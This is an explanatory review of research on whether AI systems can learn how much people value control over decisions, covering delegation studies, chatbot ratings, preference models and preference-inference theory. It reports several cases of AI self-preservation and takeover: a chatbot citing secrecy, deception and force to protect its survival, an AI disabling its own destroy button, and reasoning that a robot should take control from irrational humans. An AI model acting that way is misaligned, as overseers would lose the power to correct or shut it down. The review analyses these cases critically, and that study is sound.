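Participants' own explanations fit less well with the idea that people delegate to AI to avoid responsibility. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned responsibility. Some participants may simply have believed that the AI would decide better, but people who had talked themselves into trusting it would say the same, so these answers can't distinguish between the two.

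A learner could misread these choices in two ways. It might infer that people want AI to settle moral questions, when some only wanted to avoid responsibility for the result. It might also learn mainly from the people who delegate. A hospital manager who lets an AI decide which patients get a bed may be relieved, while the patients would rather have someone they can hold to account. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider of an imaginary layoff. People delegated to an AI mainly to be relieved of responsibility, but those affected by the decision tended to favour a human. Records of how managers use an AI would not show what the patients or the laid-off workers wanted.

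### Letting an AI do the work

So far, delegating has meant letting someone else choose. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, can also do the work while the user keeps the choice. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one use from each area.

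Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases, a lot of it in another 26%, and nothing in 16%. They would hand over the most work for messages and travel, but for mental health and emotional support they refused any automation in 32% of cases. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much work they would give it. But they trusted an AI working alone less than a human worker or a team of both, and on average they wanted the AI to take only a moderate share of the lead in such a team. Most of the sample had a positive attitude towards AI, so the wider public may be less willing to hand over work.

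Wheeler and colleagues distinguish execution, which is how much of the work the AI does, from collaboration, leadership and authority. After accounting for the other factors, they found no relation between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of the task they wanted the AI to do. For example, someone can want an agent to find flights, compare them and fill in the forms, and still want to be consulted throughout.

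The survey also asked people how they would like the AI to do each task. One respondent wanted it to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they asked it to help or to work alongside them (some asked for both). Only 8.8% of answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted to keep oversight or final authority, but these figures give that conclusion limited support.

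The other respondents may have taken this right for granted. The question didn't mention approval, and people who ask a travel agent to find them a hotel rarely add that they want to see the price before paying. A learner that used Jeon and colleagues' method to infer preferences from what people left unsaid would wrongly conclude that people who took the right for granted don't mind losing the final say. The survey had no separate question about authority that could show whether respondents had done so.

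People may also keep a task because they like doing it. Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. This worry is a reason to limit which tasks machines carry out, but it has little to do with who is in charge. Someone who loves cooking loses something when a machine makes dinner, even if she approves every menu. If she hated cooking, she might let the machine do all of it and still object strongly if it decided what her family was allowed to eat.

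Workers have similar preferences about their jobs. Wheeler and colleagues cite a survey by Shao and others that covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. This gap may come as much from pride in the work or fear of losing the job as from a wish for authority.

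### Giving up authority for good

A learner would need to distinguish three things that people can hand over:

1. Execution. The AI does the work, and the person can approve, change or reject the result.
2. A revocable choice. The AI decides, but the person can take the decision back, or at least make the next one herself.
3. Authority for good. The AI decides from then on, and the person can no longer change who decides.

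Nearly all the evidence is about letting machines carry out tasks and about delegation that people can reverse. Wheeler's respondents considered individual tasks. McDonald and Gonzalez's players could change their partner's priorities before the next round. In Schaap and Bosse's strictest condition, participants couldn't stop the transfer, but the condition covered only one investment. Those who delegated in Hüholt and Szech's experiments couldn't undo the choice or learn the result, but they gave up control of only one donation. Nobody in these studies lost the right to decide who would make later decisions. IE University's question about giving parliamentary seats to an AI comes closer, but it was hypothetical and didn't rule out taking the seats back.

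Treating revocable and permanent handovers as the same kind of loss would badly distort a learner's estimate of how much people mind losing control. Let U = B − w·L, where B is the benefit of delegating, L is the loss of control, and w is how much the person minds that loss. If a man lets an AI manage his calendar for a benefit of 0.5, a learner that counts every delegation as L = 1 will infer that his w is below 0.5. It will then predict that he would let an AI run his town permanently for any benefit above 0.5. If the learner instead counts the calendar as a loss of 0.001, because he can take it back whenever he likes, it can infer only that w is below 500. Observing a million more people hand over their calendars would not narrow this range much, because hardly anyone minds losing control enough for it to affect so small a decision.

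Small delegations may also add up to a large one. Wheeler and colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary woman who approves four of her agent's actions with a tap before she finishes her coffee. If she approved hundreds a day without reading them, she would have the final say in name only, but a learner that counted each approval as an exercise of control would detect no loss.

People who care only about results also have good reason to accept a revocable arrangement but refuse the same arrangement if it is permanent. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of bringing a town 10 units of benefit a year and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm a year. If residents can dismiss a bad AI after one year, their expected gain over ten years is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 units. If they can never dismiss it, they should expect a loss of 10 units, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Their willingness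 to try the AI would therefore be poor evidence that they would accept it permanently. If they refused a permanent arrangement, that would also tell us little about whether they object to giving up control for its own sake.

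## What users' ratings and preference models record

Companies that run chatbots have far more records of people handing decisions to machines than any experiment does. They store users' requests and invite users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can train chatbots on these ratings, so the replies that users rate highly when they hand over a decision may influence how later chatbots behave.

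Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied both kinds of record for Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. (Two of the four researchers worked there.)

### Disempowerment in a single conversation

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might have it write her public comment because she is short of time, then submit something that doesn't express her view.

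Situational disempowerment is different from losing the ability to steer one's own life. The woman who submitted the wrong comment was situationally disempowered, but she can still write the next one herself. Someone who permanently let an AI run her affairs, knowing the facts and acting on her own values, would have lost control without being situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Their results show how users react when an AI takes over some of their judgment, which is only indirect evidence about whether people mind losing control.

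The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her health. He could disempower her, but doesn't if he acts as she would want. A conversation has this potential if the chatbot confirms a doubtful belief, or if the user lets it decide who is right and wrong or make decisions that depend on her values. The researchers counted disempowerment as having occurred only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message the chatbot had written for her.

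Claude models classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated about 1 in 1,300 as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Anthropic puts the rate at 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Potential for distortion was much more common in some areas of life, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of these three distortions.

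Signs of actual disempowerment were even rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers found none for value judgments. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

Most of these users asked the AI what they should do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

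### How users rated these conversations

The researchers examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Users gave well-below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs.

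The low ratings result partly from how the researchers identified these cases. Regret was one of the signs they looked for, and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. If a user wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her and the chatbot agrees, she has no reason to give it a low rating unless she discovers the mistake. Ratings can therefore correct a chatbot only for harms that users notice.

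Users also have to notice a problem in time for their ratings to reflect it. Suppose 100 people ask for a message to send to a former partner, and 90 of them give the draft a thumbs-up. If 40 of those 90 later regret sending it but only two come back to change their rating, the record will still show 88 satisfied users.

Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. A user might have disliked being told what to do but given a thumbs-up because the chatbot was kind. The people who chose to leave ratings may also differ from other users. The researchers found the same pattern in every area of life they checked, so people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code can't fully explain it. However, many of the severe cases ran to dozens of exchanges, and users who dislike a chatbot's manner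 probably leave long before that.

The researchers also checked whether topics became more popular in months when conversations about them had more potential for disempowerment. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence of what users prefer, because potential for disempowerment and the share of conversations about mental health both rose over the period, while the share about software fell. Any two quantities that rise over the same year will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The researchers add that a topic could show a positive correlation even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in that topic than in others.

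### Testing a preference model

Developers usually train a chatbot towards the scores of a preference model, so users' ratings don't directly show what the chatbot learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of these preference models using best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N replies to the same prompt and the researcher keeps the one the preference model scores highest. With a larger N, the chosen reply more strongly reflects what the preference model scores highly.

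Suppose a fraction p of a chatbot's replies to some prompt are disempowering. If the preference model is indifferent to this, the winning reply will be disempowering with probability p, however large N is. If it always picks a disempowering reply when there is one, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and if it always avoids them when it can, the probability is p^N. With p = 0.3 and N = 8, these come to 30%, 94% and less than 0.01%. Even a strong taste that is hard to detect in a single pair of replies therefore becomes obvious when N is large.

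To find suitable prompts, the researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply. They told a second model to be as directive and validating as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that most often led it to give a disempowering reply. A third model, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and the first model judged which replies were disempowering. The researchers were testing a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

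Using the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets didn't substantially change the share of picks that were disempowering. The model would therefore have done little to discourage such replies on these prompts, but it didn't favour them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest. One possible reason is that its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. If so, its scores reflect the company's choices as well as its users' tastes.

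The average could stay unchanged even if the preference model strongly favored one kind of reply on individual prompts. If p was 0.5 throughout, and the model always picked the disempowering reply on half of the prompts and always avoided it on the other half, the overall rate would stay at 50%. The researchers give examples in which it preferred the disempowering reply. In one, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In the first reply, the chatbot orders her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. In the second, it also suggests eating first, but says that she knows her own situation best and asks what seems doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, they imply that people would pick the first reply about 73% of the time.

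The first reply probably doesn't disempower the user, who asked for a decision, got a sensible one and could ignore it. By the researchers' definition, she would be disempowered only if eating first went against her values. The grader treated directive advice as supporting disempowerment, so the test measured how bossy a reply was as well as whether it led people away from their values.

Sharma and colleagues also warn that the grader was noisy. It sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or only because one of two replies with identical advice included a phrase such as "but you know best". They think the true effects may be smaller than the ones they measured. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad replies, so the results don't show how often a preference model would favour disempowering replies in ordinary use.

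### Satisfaction or a wish to defer

The researchers suggest that people may like these replies only briefly, in which case training on their ratings works against their longer-term interests. Alternatively, the ratings may reflect what the paper calls "a robust human desire to defer".

Some of the evidence fits the first reading. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. But a person may want to be spared a decision without expecting to feel better a month later. Hüholt and Szech's participants, for example, handed a moral choice to an AI even though they would never learn what it chose. A developer could learn more by showing users the two replies again weeks later and asking which they would rather have received. If most users who had liked being told what to do now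 preferred the other reply, that would support the first reading.

Even a lasting wish to defer might concern only the decision at hand. The woman with the report wanted someone else to decide when she should eat that afternoon, but she may still have strong views about who decides where she lives.

### What the comparisons leave out

In nearly all the comparisons that preference models learn from, as with the two answers about soup, both replies leave the AI with the same amount of power. *Who's in Charge?* found some comparisons in which the replies differ in who makes a decision, but the decision is about a worksheet or a text message. Hardly any rater has to choose between a future in which people can overrule AI systems and one in which they can't.

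Studies of the data suggest that raters are instead comparing traits such as conciseness, politeness and formatting. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how relevant traits are to the comparisons in three large collections. In one of them, PRISM, conciseness scored 0.79 and politeness 0.58, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored 0.36. In a collection of votes from public chatbot contests, structured formatting scored 0.71, and voters didn't seem to favour less harmful replies. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of earlier training data, found that the most common values concerned information seeking and wisdom or knowledge, and that pro-democratic values were underrepresented.

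A preference model will still produce a score if a developer gives it a description of a world run by AI, but it has to extrapolate. The few comparisons that involve control could skew that score. Suppose people rate a reply 0.1 points higher when it spares them a decision, and that this decision makes up a thousandth of their control over their lives. A model that extrapolated in a straight line would add 100 points for taking all of their control away. In the formula U = B − w·L, it would have learned a w of −100, so people's loss of control would count as a benefit. A real preference model wouldn't extrapolate so crudely, but these comparisons don't show at what point people would start to object.

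When the comparisons don't cover a question, how a preference model scores the answers may depend on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how preference models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, ranked words associated with different values. Those built on Llama leaned towards agency, meaning the pursuit and achievement of one's own goals, and those built on Gemma leaned towards communion, meaning bonds with other people. The original language models already had the same leanings. It isn't clear how either leaning would affect scores for answers about AI power, since a model that favours agency might favour it in people or in machines. But two developers could collect the same comparisons about everyday questions and end up with preference models that favour different answers about who should be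 in charge.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) that human feedback can prevent openly harmful replies but may not prevent a chatbot from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. They asked a chatbot trained only to be helpful how it would protect something essential to its survival. It listed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

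To address this, the researchers wrote principles against such statements. A language model used them to choose between pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. This preference model was significantly better at picking the harmless answer than ones trained on human comparisons. A single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", worked almost as well.

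The experiment shows that a preference model can learn to penalise talk of wanting power. But it learned this from principles that a few researchers had written, so its scores are poor evidence that the public dislikes AI power. It also learned to judge what chatbots say about their own desires, so a model like this might give a low score to a chatbot that says it wants to run the economy and a high score to one that never mentions power but gradually comes to run the economy by being useful.

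### Asking about control directly

Researchers have begun to collect judgments that bear more directly on human control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots support people's ability to shape their own future. It covers six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging users to learn and leaving important decisions to them. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 requests, and another model scored the replies by deducting points for specified faults.

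The average score for each behaviour was between 24% and 42%, and developers differed widely. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Scores didn't rise reliably as models became more capable. For example, Anthropic's score for keeping social boundaries, which includes turning down requests to be someone's romantic partner, fell from 93.5% for one older model to 12.7% for a newer one.

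These scores measure what the researchers think supports agency, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer chatbots with lower scores. In the important-decisions test, the user asks the chatbot to decide for her and gives reasons why it should, and the chatbot earns points by declining. The researchers also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. These people looked for faults, as the language model had, and didn't say which reply they would like to receive. The agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on whether a reply supports someone's agency, a system learning from their ratings will find it hard to tell how much they value agency.

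Developers have also asked the public what principles their chatbots should follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how Anthropic collected suggestions from about 1,000 people in 2023 and reduced them to 75 principles. About half overlapped with the company's own principles, and the public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. This method improves on ratings because anyone who worries about AI taking control can propose a principle against it. But it has the same weakness as the off-switch polls, since people can support a principle without giving anything up.

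For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of several prompts. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its chatbots, and found about 80% agreement. The model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised that figure. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

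OpenAI says that such public feedback is meant to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI. But the study gave participants little chance to say how much control they wanted. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants judged the replies without weighing one principle against another. The company acknowledges that its method may not have covered wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. It also made the final decisions, adopting some of the changes that the rankings suggested but not others.

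Knowing people's reasons would help a learner distinguish a dislike of being controlled from a dislike of bad results. *CoVal*, a later OpenAI project by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), published a dataset that pairs disputed prompts with criteria the public wrote for judging replies, so others can see why people preferred one reply to another. Those reasons may conflict. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the PRISM data, finds that people openly disagree about guardrails on AI, and warns that training a single preference model on everyone's answers can erase minority views.

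A developer could build differences in control into the comparisons by showing people two AI agents that book the same holiday at the same price. One keeps permanent access to the user's bank account, and the other gives it up when the job is done. Because the results are identical, a consistent preference for the second agent would show that people care about what an AI can do afterwards. It would not show whether they object to the access itself or fear that the agent will misuse it. To separate those motives, the developer would also have to vary the stated likelihood of misuse, and participants would have to believe it.

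## Whether a learner would read the wish for control as a value or a mistake

Suppose a woman often makes a certain kind of decision herself, although an AI would make it better. A system that learns from her behaviour may predict that she will keep doing so without distinguishing whether she values deciding for herself or is making a mistake that she would like someone to correct.

On average, her own decisions are worth 60 units to her and the AI's would be worth 70, but she keeps the decision 60% of the time. With two options, the noisy-choice model becomes

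P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·D))

D is how much better keeping the decision seems to her than giving it away, including any control premium, and β is again her reliability. The formula gives 60% whenever β·D is about 0.405, and very different accounts of her meet that condition:

| What she values and believes | D | β |
|---|---|---|
| She has a control premium of 20 and knows what the AI can do | 60 + 20 − 70 = 10 | 0.0405 |
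| She has a control premium of 11 and knows what the AI can do | 60 + 11 − 70 = 1 | 0.405 |
| She has a control premium of 15 and knows what the AI can do | 60 + 15 − 70 = 5 | 0.081 |
| She has no control premium and wrongly believes the AI's decisions are worth 55 | 60 − 55 = 5 | 0.081 |

If her premium is 20, letting the AI decide would give her results worth 10 more but take away control she values at 20. If she only underrates the AI, she would gain the 10 and lose nothing. A learner that accepts the false-belief account will correct her belief and then expect her to keep the decision only 31% of the time. It will attribute the remaining refusals to random error, and could prevent those errors too by no longer asking her.

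More observations would rule out some of these accounts. If the AI improved until its decisions were worth 90, a woman with a premium of 20 would still keep the decision 40% of the time, while one with a premium of 11 would almost never keep it. But a woman with a premium of 15 would keep it 23% of the time, and so would one who instead underrates the AI by 15. The two would also choose alike at every other level of performance, as long as the second always underrates the AI by the same amount, so more choices of this kind can't show whether a woman has a premium or a mistaken belief.

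### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of behaviour would leave the question open. They imagine an AI that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It tries to split this behaviour, π, into two parts: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of her biases. The two parts have to reproduce her behaviour:

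p(R) = π

Any R can satisfy this equation, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π. The woman in the example might hate making decisions and have a planner that makes her keep them anyway. Without some assumption about p, the AI can't put a useful limit on the harm it might do. Whatever it does, under some R that fits her behaviour it will fall short of the best it could have done for her by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

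When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of p and R by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Some absurd accounts are very simple by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and acts purely by reflex. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds.

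These accounts are short because any program containing a correct account of someone's wants and errors can also compute her behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an absurd account, so the absurd account can't be much longer than the shortest one available. Reversing a sensible account takes just as little code. The program flips the sign of R and has the planner aim for the worst outcome instead of the best, and the behaviour stays the same. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who values control from one who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

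Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account would be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length only as a conjecture, and their formal results assume a reasonable programming language. But even if the conjecture were false, a learner could not rely on length to choose the sensible account over the reversed one, because the two are about equally short.

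People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and think a learner would need some too. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of someone red in the face and shouting insults. Observers assume that he is angry and that this isn't a good thing.

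The theorem is less bleak in practice than it sounds, because nobody would build a learner with no assumptions. Nearly everyone understands the shouting man the same way, but people don't share an assumption that would settle the woman's case. Conly and Raz would disagree about whether someone who gives up 10 units to make her own decision has made a mistake.

### Correcting people by taking over

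Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define an AI as overriding what a person wants when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those wants badly. The definition has no neutral starting point, so an AI also overrides her if it could make her perfectly rational but leaves her as she is. They conclude that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination. Adding a term to R for who decides could capture it, but the learner would then have to find out how large that term is, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

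Learning about people's mistakes also carries a risk. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Users were more likely to finish a video that matched either, but they benefited only if it matched their preferences.

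A system that had full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them about 2.4 units a day worse off than if they had done something else. A system that picked the videos users would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but left them about 3 units better off. Among systems that started with partial information, the one that had information only about users' preferences did the least harm. The one that had information only about their weaknesses began by exploiting those weaknesses as much as it could.

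The model assumes that users gain nothing from being tricked, so it was bound to show some harm. Still, it illustrates why Gorman and Armstrong think it more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. They recommend teaching an AI values directly, rather than first teaching it people's biases and having it deduce their values from behaviour. If a learner concludes that people refuse AI control only because they stick with whatever arrangement they already have, it has also learned that it could end the refusals by making AI control the existing arrangement.

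Some normative assumptions that people would accept could still count against human control. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". Many people would agree to that, but a learner that applied it might treat a dread of being ruled by machines as a fear to remove.

### Telling a bias from a preference

Several biases could make someone keep control of a decision, even when this leaves her worse off, without valuing control. She may be overconfident. She may be attached to the status quo and keep whichever arrangement she already has. Or she may have an illusion of control and believe that a random draw is more likely to go her way if she makes it herself.

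Researchers can test for each of these mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues allowed for overconfidence and still found a premium. To test for attachment to the status quo, researchers could initially give the decision to half of the participants and to an AI for the other half. If 60% of the first group keep the decision and 60% of the second group take it back, people prefer to decide. If 60% keep it but only 40% take it back, people are sticking with what they have. Bartling and colleagues' principals all started with the decision, so this attachment may explain some of their premium. To test for the illusion of control, researchers could ask people to estimate the odds when they choose and when someone else does. Someone who thinks the odds are the same but still pays to choose doesn't have the illusion.

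A wish that began as a bias can also become a value. A man may have started running his own affairs because he overrated his judgement, and still want to run them after learning that he overrated it. To tell whether he values this control, a learner would have to see whether he keeps the wish under conditions in which people usually correct their mistakes.

One such condition is better information. Learning the AI's true record should reduce the refusals of the woman in the example from 60% to 31% if she had only underrated the AI, but should not change them if she had a premium of 15 and already knew the record. This test works only if she believes what she is told. She may be right to doubt figures that come from the AI that would take over, and a learner that treated her doubt as another bias could explain away any refusal.

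A learner could also show people their past choices and ask which ones, on reflection, were mistakes. This would break the tie in the example, but the answers may be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of them. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values.

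Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so some people may have no settled view about AI control until someone asks them. It then matters who asks, because an AI that stood to gain power might choose the arguments that favour it and later find that people agreed on reflection.

People could also try both arrangements, for example by spending a month with each before choosing. This is better evidence than asking them to imagine each one, but it works only for arrangements they can leave, which excludes a permanent loss of control. Someone who likes the month with the AI in control may also just have got used to it.

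A learner might find out more by looking at how people reach a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She stays in the hand either because she wants his money and thinks she will win, or because she wants to seduce him and hopes to flatter him by losing. If she is calculating the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, but if she is judging his hand from his confident manner, she is probably trying to seduce him. Similarly, someone who studies an AI's record before turning it down is probably weighing results, while someone who never looks may have another objection or may be in a hurry.

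A designer could have the AI treat a refusal as a mistake only if the person calls it one after learning the facts. Behaviour can't show that this rule is correct, but there is a good argument for it. If the AI respects a refusal that was really a mistake, the woman loses 10 units each time until she realises. If it overrules a refusal that expressed a value, it may also remove her chance to object later. Losing that chance hardly matters for a single decision, but it could be disastrous if the AI were taking over a government.

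### When words and deeds conflict

A person may tell a pollster that humans must stay in charge while letting an AI assistant run her week. Her answer may be unreliable because she gave up nothing by saying it, and she may have relied on the assistant only because she was busy. Gorman and Armstrong describe a study of clicks on web links in which some people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that treated those clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have made their search harder. People could likewise be spending hours with AI assistants because it has become difficult to do things without them.

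Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They asked 267 US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each copy then predicted which lottery the person would pick from each of 13 new pairs.

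The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy with the instructions 71%, and an AI that knew nothing about the person 65%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy choices were not. People's difficulty putting their preferences into words seems to explain most of the gap between choices and instructions, because instructions Claude wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the AI that predicted them better, which is not reliably better than guessing.

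This is good evidence that choices predict later choices, but it doesn't show that choices are a better guide to what people value. Ellis and Huang scored each AI by whether it matched what the person went on to choose, so an AI that reproduced a consistent mistake was scored as correct. Choices had their largest advantage among people who often showed Allais-type patterns, such as preferring a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but preferring a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about whether these patterns were errors. Ellis and Huang leave cases in which people's words and choices truly diverge to future research.

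How an AI resolves such a conflict may depend on which company built it. Given choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference reflects the companies' training methods, though they didn't test that. If the same difference applied to control, one AI might give more weight to a user's statement that she wants the final say, and another to her habit of never using it.

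Choices may lose their advantage over written instructions when the decision is about control. Ellis and Huang designed their new lotteries to resemble the old ones, but choices about calendars and shopping don't resemble a decision to hand over a government. Even for choices about money, *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found that a language model learned people's preferences reliably in some regions and persistently failed in others. Written instructions may be the best evidence available on rare decisions, and in the lottery experiment they improved the AI two thirds as much as choices did (6 percentage points compared with 9).

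A learner could also look for more revealing choices. Laidlaw and Russell, who showed that uncertain decisions reveal trade-offs that obvious ones hide, also calculate how many decisions an observer needs:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

Here m is the number of decisions, ε is the largest error the observer will accept in estimating the trade-off (on a scale from 0 to 1), and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger error. The value p measures how many decisions fall close to the point where the person would change her answer. If p is 1 and both ε and δ are 0.05, 74 decisions are enough. If only a tenth as many decisions are close calls, the observer needs 738, and nobody will make even 74 decisions about whether to give up authority permanently.

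Their method can handle some kinds of error. If an emergency doctor is too rushed to check anything except blood pressure and heart rate, an observer can still work out how she weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. Under further conditions, the observer can do this without knowing which information she ignores. But the observer has to know how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack. The analysis also assumes that the doctor makes the best use of the information she considers, so it doesn't cover the woman who might wrongly believe that the AI's decisions are worth 55. Uncertain decisions could show how large her premium appears to be, but not whether a mistaken belief explains it.

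### Writing human power into the objective

Designers could avoid the problem by making human power the AI's goal, as with Heitzig and Potham's key-fetching robot, whether or not people's behaviour shows that they value it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the idea further and derive a measure of one person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the person's chance of reaching goal g, reduced if reaching it takes a long time, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. They suggest setting ζ at 2. With that setting, someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has zero bits of power, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

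They then combine everyone's power in a way that favours those with the least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum here is over people, and a larger ξ (xi) protects the weakest more strongly. Suppose ξ is 1 and everybody has one bit of power. If one person lost their bit, P would fall no matter how much power a second person gained. But if two other people each went from one bit to slightly more than two, P would rise despite that loss. The sum therefore offers some, but limited, protection against an AI that helps a few people dominate everyone else.

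The AI doesn't need to learn R, but it still needs p, a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. That model affects how many options the AI gives people. Under the noisy-choice model, the AI would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, because people with too many options make more mistakes. With ζ at 2, that is about 19 options if the AI thinks β is 3 and about six if it thinks β is 2. An AI that took people's refusals as a sign of poor judgement could therefore estimate a lower β and give them fewer options while trying to increase their power.

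An AI with p but not R also knows people's weaknesses but not their values, which Gorman and Armstrong consider the most dangerous combination. Heitzig and Potham's AI would have no reason to exploit those weaknesses for profit, but it might deceive people about how others will behave if doing so helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

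In some situations, the objective does give the AI good reasons to respect people's decisions. If someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time and is fairly patient, the AI will ask her to confirm an order once and then obey. It checks with her because she makes errors, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's robot treats such errors as a reason to take over.

But when Heitzig and Potham analysed an AI with a pause button and a button that would destroy it, they found that it would usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help and leave people able to reach fewer goals. Anyone who wants people to have the final say would object to the AI disabling that button, however many goals it helped people reach.

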